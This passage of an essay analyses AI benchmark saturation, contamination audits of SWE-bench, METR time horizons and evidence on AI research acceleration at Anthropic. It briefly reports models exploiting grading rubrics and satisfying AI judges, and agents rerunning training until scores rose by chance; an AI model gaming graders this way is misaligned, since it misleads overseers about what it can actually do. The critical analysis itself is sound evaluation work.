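| Models gained the ability | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Answers leaked into training | Falls | Falls |
| Developers trained towards the format | Stays the same | Falls |
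| Remaining items are faulty | Rises | Rises |

Several causes usually act together, and it is hard to show that the new items are equally difficult, as with Mercor's private version of GDPval.

SWE-bench Verified is an example of how models and test items can both contribute to a plateau in scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the items were responsible for the remaining failures.

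Its audit found 82 faulty items among the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the leading model. Progress would then have slowed because scores had almost no room left to rise.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each item and having it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some items. Gemini recited part of a task and the human fix when given only the item's identifier, and Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It did not estimate how many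 points this exposure added, so the scores can't be corrected to show the models' real ability.

In a November analysis, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the official leaderboard as it stood on 1 September. Their results suggest that the benchmark stopped ranking models before the models had exhausted its items. The top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Together, however, the ten had solved 91% of the items, so at least 35 or so of the 82 faulty items must have been passable, whether by memory, a lucky guess or ordinary skill. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark is saturated if its real ceiling is about 84%, and only stagnated if the ceiling is well above 90%.

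OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of its items. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required functionality. Some tests were wrong. One project had a bug that made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the project's tests from before the fix, so a model that programmed the operator correctly would fail. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

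### From a saturated benchmark to automated work

Saturation alone doesn't show that models have mastered a benchmark's items, since any of the four causes can produce it. The argument "this benchmark is saturated, so AI has automated the work" starts by assuming that they have.

The argument also assumes that a passing output is usable. On SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The score also overstates how often the code works. Dong and colleagues report that 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions fail stronger tests. A correction of that size would lower a score of 80% to about 66%.

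Inferring automation from saturation also requires assuming that the benchmark's items make up the work. Fixing bugs, however many, would not show that a model can decide which features a product needs.

Finally, the argument assumes that people have handed the work over to AI. According to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Some may be slow to adopt what already works, but others may have tried to hand over the whole task and had to redo it.

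If models saturated a benchmark through real ability, they will usually succeed at least on similar tasks that come with similar instructions and materials. A company with a backlog of small, clearly described bugs can rely on this, which is worth a lot of money.

The models may also perform much better than a benchmark requires for a pass. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The tests for these tasks measure a quantity such as speed but report only whether it passes a threshold. Three models tied on pass rates. In one task, every attempt by the three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median solution gave a 10.9-fold speed-up, while the other two models achieved 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution.

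A saturated benchmark can also no longer rank the best systems, though it may still rank the rest. ALE-Bench contains 40 programming contests. When Dong and colleagues counted a model as passing a contest if it matched the median human contestant, the ten best recent models were tied. But across all 95 recent models, the ranking by passes still agreed closely with the ranking by contest rating (Kendall's τ of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a buyer could still have used passes to choose between two cheap models.

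When the researchers gave credit for beating the median human, the top ten split into three distinguishable groups. They recommend this kind of scoring as a remedy for saturation, but it requires a measurable quantity. They found such a quantity in 20% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled. A contest score or a running time can improve on the human reference, but someone would first have to define what counts as an improvement for a strategy memo.

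### Why saturated tests still count as evidence

A test that models now pass may still have measured something important earlier. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was informative for a while. In September 2024, its top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and fell into three distinguishable groups, and later contamination doesn't make those differences meaningless. OpenAI still says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

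MATH-500 better illustrates the risk of dismissing high scores. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with it, so in 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have attributed scores of 99% to memorisation. Memorisation can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof that followed in 2026. The proof doesn't show that earlier models achieved their full MATH-500 scores without memorisation, but anyone who had ignored the rise in mathematics scores because of contamination would have been badly unprepared for it.

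Scores on different benchmarks also rise together, even across fields. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. Models may have a general ability that affects all the scores, in which case even a flawed coding test gave some evidence about other work. Or developers may improve models in each field separately, perhaps by buying training data for each, and happen to make progress in all of them at once. A coding score would then be much weaker evidence about a field that developers had neglected.

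Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). A participant in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* calls the present almost "a golden age of benchmarking". More capable models give benchmarks more to measure, even if benchmarks answer a shrinking share of people's questions about AI. These views are compatible. People can learn more from tests every year and still be further from knowing whether AI can do a whole job, because that question has become harder too.

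### The hours that no benchmark scores

Suppose tasks like those on saturated benchmarks take up 70% of a job's hours, and AI now does them instantly, with no need for checking. The other 30% still takes as long as before, so the whole job gets done at most about 3.3 times as fast (1 / 0.3).

AI output usually does need checking. If *p* is the share of hours that the scored tasks used to take and *r* is the extra review, as a share of the job's old hours, then

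maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *r*).

With *p* at 70%, extra review that takes 10% of the original time lowers the maximum speedup from 3.3x to 2.5x, and 20% lowers it to 2x. If review takes as long as the work it replaced, automation saves no time.

Without *r*, this is Amdahl's law, which gives how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to work with AI agents, where human judgement is the part that extra agents can't speed up.

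Jobs could still be lost despite the bound. If an employer has a fixed amount of this work and review takes no extra time, three people can do what ten did before.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for most jobs. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises Wang and colleagues' study of 43 benchmarks, which together covered 56.5% of work activities. If those activities also made up 56.5% of working hours and could be done in no time, the bound would be 2.3. But the study counted kinds of activity, and some take up far more of the week than others. It also counted an activity as covered if any benchmark task matched it, however badly models did on that task.

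### When framing and review get faster too

The unscored 30% of the work need not stay fixed. For example, a job that used to take 100 hours might include 30 unscored hours, split equally between framing, review and everything else, such as client meetings. In each row of the table, the scored tasks take AI zero hours.

| What happens to the rest | Framing | Review | Other | Total hours | Speed-up |
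|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Review doubles | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Review doubles, then AI halves framing and review | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Review doubles, then AI cuts both to a tenth | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 7.7 |
| Framing and review take no time | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

Each hour saved raises the speed-up more as the total time falls. For a job that originally took 100 hours, cutting the time from 40 hours to 35 raises the speed-up from 2.5 times to 2.9, while cutting it from 13 hours to 8 raises the speed-up from 7.7 times to 12.5. A small improvement in framing or review could therefore speed up a job more than another large improvement in tasks that AI already does quickly.

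Review is easier to speed up where a program can do the checking. Liang points out that automated tests and formal proofs can make checking take almost no effort, but that somebody still has to decide what a correct result would be. In Liang's model, a person briefly checks every decision and has to specify the ones the agent can't infer. An agent that correctly infers 90% of what the person wants needs about a seventh as much human effort as one that infers nothing. However, a task twice as long still needs twice the effort, no matter how good the agent is. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and that it might not apply to an agent that kept learning during a task. It also might not fully apply to an agent that could follow one high-level instruction through hundreds of smaller decisions.

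Progress on the remainder may also come in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which a "chain" is a run of neighbouring steps that AI carries out by itself. The model predicts that productivity rises unevenly as AI improves. Suppose a job has five steps, AI can do all but the third, and a person checks the work at the end of each chain. The person then does one step and two checks. If AI becomes able to do the third step, the person only does one check, at the end of the job.

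The bound also assumes that people keep doing the same work. A consultant might spend 30 hours framing and reviewing a study of housing in one city, and 70 hours producing it. If AI does the production, the consultant could finish in 30 hours, or could use the same framing to study ten cities. Without AI, the ten-city study would take 730 hours, even if nobody had to review the additional cities separately. With AI, it would take 80 hours, made up of the original 30 and 5 hours of review for each city. AI would therefore make the larger study about nine times as fast, while it could make a single study at most 3.3 times as fast. Liang attributes the general point to Gustafson's law, which computer scientists contrast with Amdahl's law. The larger study is useful only if a client wants ten cities and the framing that worked for the first suits the others.

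People may also spend the saved time doing the rest better. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of different tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole result. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. A lawyer might still take a week over a contract, but spend most of it finding out what the client is afraid of. The lawyer would save no hours, but the client might get a much better contract. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that firms can also redesign the human part of a job once AI has taken over the rest. Today's division of hours is therefore a poor guide to the human share in five years.

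### How builders choose new items

Once a benchmark saturates, builders usually replace it with a harder one on which the best models start low and then improve quickly. Both patterns depend partly on which tasks the builders chose. They want tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models. For APEX-Agents, the builders used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work.

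The effect can be large. Suppose a builder collects 1,000 tasks from an office. The current model always succeeds on 500, succeeds half the time on 200 and never succeeds on 300. The builder runs it once on each task and keeps only the failures, which will be about 100 of the tasks it sometimes completes and all 300 that it never does. The model scores 0% on the new benchmark, even though it averages 60% on the office's tasks. If somebody runs the same model again, it will pass about 50 of the 400 by chance and score about 12.5% without having improved.

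Suppose a newer model always succeeds on the uncertain tasks and on 100 of the impossible ones. It scores 80% on the original 1,000 tasks, 20 points more than the first model. On the benchmark, it passes 200 of 400 tasks, so the published score rises from 0% to 50%. Someone who saw only the benchmark would underestimate the first model and overestimate the speed of progress.

The choice of pass mark can have a similar effect. When the pass mark is the median human's score, five models pass 39 of ALE-Bench's 40 contests, so the benchmark looks nearly solved. Dong and colleagues raised the mark to the winner's score, which separated the newest models better. But 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest, which makes them appear to have no ability. The researchers conclude that a higher mark only moves the range of ability that a pass-or-fail test can measure.

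Benchmark builders also favour items they can grade cheaply, and developers can often use the same kind of grading to train models on thousands of similar tasks. Scores on these items are therefore likely to rise faster than performance on work that takes an expert a day to judge. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but much better understood than creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

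Benchmarks are replaced so often that these effects are hard to see. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven laboratories published with their leading models, and found that only a third of the results for agents were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous leading model. Benchmark builders could help by publishing scores on a random sample of all the tasks they collected, including the easy ones, alongside scores on the hard set. In the office example, a manager deciding what to hand over to AI would learn much more from the scores on the random sample, 60% and 80%, than from those on the hard set, 0% and 50%.

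## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over

AI will probably keep getting better at checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a program can grade, but it may not improve as fast at work that is hard to specify or verify. The current gap in performance between the two isn't enough to tell whether it will. If models improve equally fast at both, AI will handle vague assignments in a year or two as well as it handles clear ones now. If they improve more slowly at vague work, the gap will keep growing.

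### Time horizons and the curve behind them

Much of the disagreement concerns METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve,

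success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the same curve gives a horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so *β* was roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour ones.

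A model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds of success across two-hour tasks as a whole, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares a two-hour task with what a new hire could do in two hours, since people who know a project would be faster.

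METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had few tasks long enough to challenge that model, and none over 30 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to about seven. The times for humans to complete the tasks are also rough, since METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

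In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons without changing the doubling time. One untested bias could still change the trend. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

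Equal multiples of a time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. The logistic curve is based on the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

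METR designed these tasks to have clear success criteria that a program can check, so the trend alone provides no evidence about other work.

### The case that it carries over

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents were improving more slowly on messier tasks. They gave their longer tasks a "messiness" score, with one point for each of 16 features that are common in real work and rare in tests. Some features concern the surroundings, such as whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake, whether conditions change while it works, and whether it has to coordinate with others in real time. Others are closer to specification, such as whether the instructions leave out how the grader awards points and whether the agent lacks a way to check its own result. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar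 rate on both.

This is direct evidence that the gap is a delay, and the delay is easy to calculate. If horizons on clean work are *k* times as long as on messy work, and both double every *d* months, messy work is behind by

*d* × log₂ *k* months.

In METR's study of open-source maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times as long for passing the tests as for having its work accepted by maintainers. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the second lags the first by less than ten months. People who think progress on checkable tasks carries over can therefore accept nearly all the maintainers' findings and still expect AI to meet the maintainers' standards soon.

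However, the messiness result covers only a narrow range. The tasks averaged about 3 out of 16 points for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. They showed only that progress on very clean tasks extended to fairly clean ones.

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons, and Epoch AI has found that benchmark scores in different fields rise together. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, is the widest test. It had more than 40 language models attempt examples written for more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the job rated the responses in over 17,000 evaluations. A response succeeded if a manager would find it at least minimally sufficient without edits.

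Models improved at nearly all kinds of tasks. The success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, and newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the tasks that involve text). No program graded this work, so the gains extend to tasks where people have to judge quality for themselves.

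Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's, but each doubling reflects a much smaller improvement. In their data, success falls so slowly with task length that a slight gain greatly extends the horizon, the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model completes a task half the time, doubling its horizon raises success on that task to only 52% on their curve, compared with 60% on METR's curve for Opus 4.6. Mertens and colleagues find that the failure rate takes 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. On METR's curve, with the horizon growing tenfold each year, failures on the same task would fall from 50% to 20% within a year.

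The MIT data therefore give stronger evidence that progress carries over to a wide range of tasks than that it carries over at the same speed. The data stop in 2025, and models may have improved faster since. Every task started from a written assignment, and the data include only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most such tasks by 2029. They call this an upper bound and expect near-perfect or superior work to take several years longer.

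In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

Proving a great conjecture requires choosing well among approaches, even though the problem is fully specified. AI research also resembles mathematics more than most jobs do, because a researcher who invents a training method can run it and see whether the model improves. If AI became an excellent AI researcher, it could look for ways to train models on work that nobody can grade automatically. If it found them, progress would carry over even if no skill learned in mathematics had transferred directly.

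The inference from progress in mathematics to progress in research is weak, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof immediately, while an experiment can produce a plausible number for a bad reason. In the experiments that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI ran this year, agents gave up good ideas after weak tests and reran training until the score improved by chance. Models might well stop making these mistakes, but the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when they will.

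### Why training may favour checkable work

The case against carry-over starts from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries a programming problem 16 times and passes the tests 4 times. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, so passing attempts count +0.75 and failing ones −0.25. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in the passing attempts, without needing a human example or an explanation of why those attempts worked.

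Reinforcement learning needs a grader that is fast and hard to fool. A run with 10,000 problems and 16 attempts at each produces 160,000 attempts to grade. Automated tests can grade them overnight, but an expert who spent half an hour on each would need about 40 working years. Judging a new research direction takes longer still, because nobody knows for months whether it was a good one. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, uses the example of research directions to explain why reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply elsewhere. On this view, scores in different fields rise together because developers have found automatic graders for many fields, and the rise will not extend to fields without them.

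Skills learned on checkable tasks could still transfer to other tasks. A model that learns to check its assumptions while fixing programs may also check them while analysing sales, but training rewards this habit only to the extent that it helps the model pass the tests. If every assignment in training is complete, for example, the model gains nothing by asking whether the assignment is sensible.

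Developers have tried to extend the method by rewarding models for meeting a rubric. An AI judge reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets, and the reward is

reward = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied this to research plans. A language model extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. A copy of the model in training then graded the plans, with access to rubrics that the planner couldn't see. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals. Training on one field also improved plans in others.

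That is good evidence that training can improve performance on tasks without a correct answer. It doesn't show that models can choose goals well, because each goal came from a paper that somebody had already thought worth writing. The experts also judged plans that nobody carried out. Models in Epoch AI's tests had trouble turning promising directions into feasible experiments, so a plan that experts prefer may not lead to better research.

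The larger danger is that a model learns to satisfy the judge. Models have already exploited the rubrics of APEX-Agents, and the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index overrated newer models. Evaluators can correct a score for such errors afterwards, but in training the errors compound, because each round reinforces the behavior that the judge wrongly rewarded.

One remedy is to keep changing the rubric. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write long research reports and revised the grading criteria during training in response to the model's outputs, much as maintainers add a rule after somebody breaks it. This works as long as the system that revises the rubric can identify what is wrong with the new outputs. METR tested the same ability by having models score philosophical arguments, and found it below the human level.

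### What happens to tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates had generally risen since January, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

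The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Whether work can be checked doesn't fully explain this difference, because engineers can test and time inference code, and some checkable work is very hard.

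*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal results, and similar ones from Google, with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons that METR would be expected to find. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, when real work is messier.

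At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only 18 months. The growth rate of the internal horizon therefore matters more than its length. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the strongest evidence against carry-over in the comparison, because it suggests that the delay is getting longer.

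The success rates suggest the opposite. If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with length about as steeply as on METR's, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a 50% horizon nearly six times as long. That is about two and a half doublings since March, or roughly one every three months. This estimate is rough, but it shows that OpenAI's data can give a fast or a slow trend, depending on the success rate and the months chosen.

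The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible regardless of length, because a file is missing or the researcher asked for the wrong thing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With *β* at 0.6, this makes the measured 80% horizon ten times shorter, even though the agent is no worse. Naam lists impossible tasks among the critics' objections. Such tasks could explain much of the gap in length, but a constant share of them would not explain slow growth.

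Changes in what people delegate could keep the overall success rate flat even as agents improve. Suppose that in March researchers delegate 100 clear tasks and agents complete 40. By October, agents can complete 60% of clear tasks, up from 40%, and 20% of vague ones, up from 5%, but researchers now delegate 50 of each. Agents complete 30 clear tasks and 10 vague ones, so the overall success rate is still 40%. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the shift toward longer tasks but not for a shift toward vaguer ones.

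Selection also works in the other direction, because people don't hand over work that they expect an agent to spoil. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced, so researchers had probably framed most of the tasks behind the success rates before handing them over. The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many that are hard to verify. OpenAI's figures are much closer to real work than a benchmark is, but they too may come mainly from the part of that work that can be checked.

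### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI could do only the checkable part of research, the speed of research as a whole should hit a limit, so it matters whether AI companies are making faster progress. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

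Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

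In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers that Anthropic's researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them *c* for compute and *s* for software. If total growth doubles and compute grows as before, software growth has to rise by a factor of

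(2(*s* + *c*) − *c*) / *s* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

This is 2.5 if compute previously grew half as fast as software efficiency, and 3 if the two grew equally fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding software improvements takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). Under this assumption, making discoveries two to three times as fast without extra experimental compute requires four to nine times the labour.

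Finally, faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's estimate is therefore about ten times, though it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With METR's 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers, the first two steps give a speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2. With Cotra's range of 2 to 3 but labour at three-quarters of the weight, they give 2.5 to 4.3. In July, Kwa (2026) instead started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In all of Kwa's economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree.

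A tenfold speed-up would suggest that AI was helping with work that is hard to specify, because the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If choosing questions and interpreting results used to take 20% of researchers' time, and AI did everything else instantly, they could work at most five times as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would need AI's help with those decisions too. Cotra describes the speed-up as if researchers could think and read ten times faster, as well as type faster.

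But a lab could also discover things faster without better judgement. An agent that runs fifty experiments overnight may find the same good idea that a talented researcher would have picked at once, even though it lacks the researcher's judgement. This works in AI research because experiments have measurable results and can be run quickly, whereas a company can't try fifty reorganisations overnight and keep the best.

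The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR's staff saw the evidence and were free to publish their highest-level conclusions, which makes the assessment much more credible than a company's own announcement. But they also say that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether they chose the right one.

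METR's estimate explicitly concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, but this qualification is easily lost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. AECI is also an index of benchmarks, so it would have risen just as much if all the extra progress had been on checkable tasks. Using the index to show that AI is getting better at work in general therefore assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

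Even for checkable tasks, the claim "twice as fast" requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has one. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of this problem. The doubling at Anthropic could be real, or points on the index could have become easier to earn.

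Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts in favour of carry-over, since sceptics predict that a shortage of good judgement will be such a bottleneck. But the shortage may not be visible yet. If review and framing used to take a fifth of a lab's working time and have not got faster, they would take up half of it only once the lab worked two and a half times as fast overall.

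### Where the two sides disagree

Patel and Cotra don't claim that AI is already as good at vague work as at clear work, and Naam calls the real-world results impressive. They disagree about the pace of improvement on vague work, about how far training can go without a reliable grader, and about whether AI research needs the kind of judgement that graders miss. Evidence on each is possible to collect:

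| What to measure | Result that favours carry-over | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| New models' success on a fixed set of old requests, clear and vague | The delay between clear and vague requests stays constant or shrinks | The delay grows with each generation |
| Expert verdicts on models that developers trained further on checkable tasks alone | Research designs and strategy papers improve along with code | Only the code improves |
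| Who makes the decisions in projects that succeed | Agents choose questions and drop bad ones, and researchers rarely overrule them | Researchers make a growing share of their contribution by choosing and correcting |
| Pace of progress as agents take over the remaining coding | It keeps accelerating | It levels off while researchers spend most of their time on decisions |

AI companies could produce the first row almost immediately because they have records of what their researchers asked for, including badly worded and mistaken requests. They could give the same requests to each new model and have the researchers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Changes in delegation would then no longer distort the trend. The growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon would either speed up or stay slow, and one side would have to revise its forecasts.

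A recent pilot shows how to avoid this distortion when measuring how much AI helps people. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

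Few results are easier to check than a script's running time. METR could repeat the experiment with a task that is harder to check, such as designing a new evaluation, and have experts grade the designs blind. If the newer model again saved people nearly half their time, that would be strong evidence that progress carries over, at least while a person is still involved. If it saved them almost no time, it would seem much more likely that the gains from one generation to the next depend on which graders developers happen to have.
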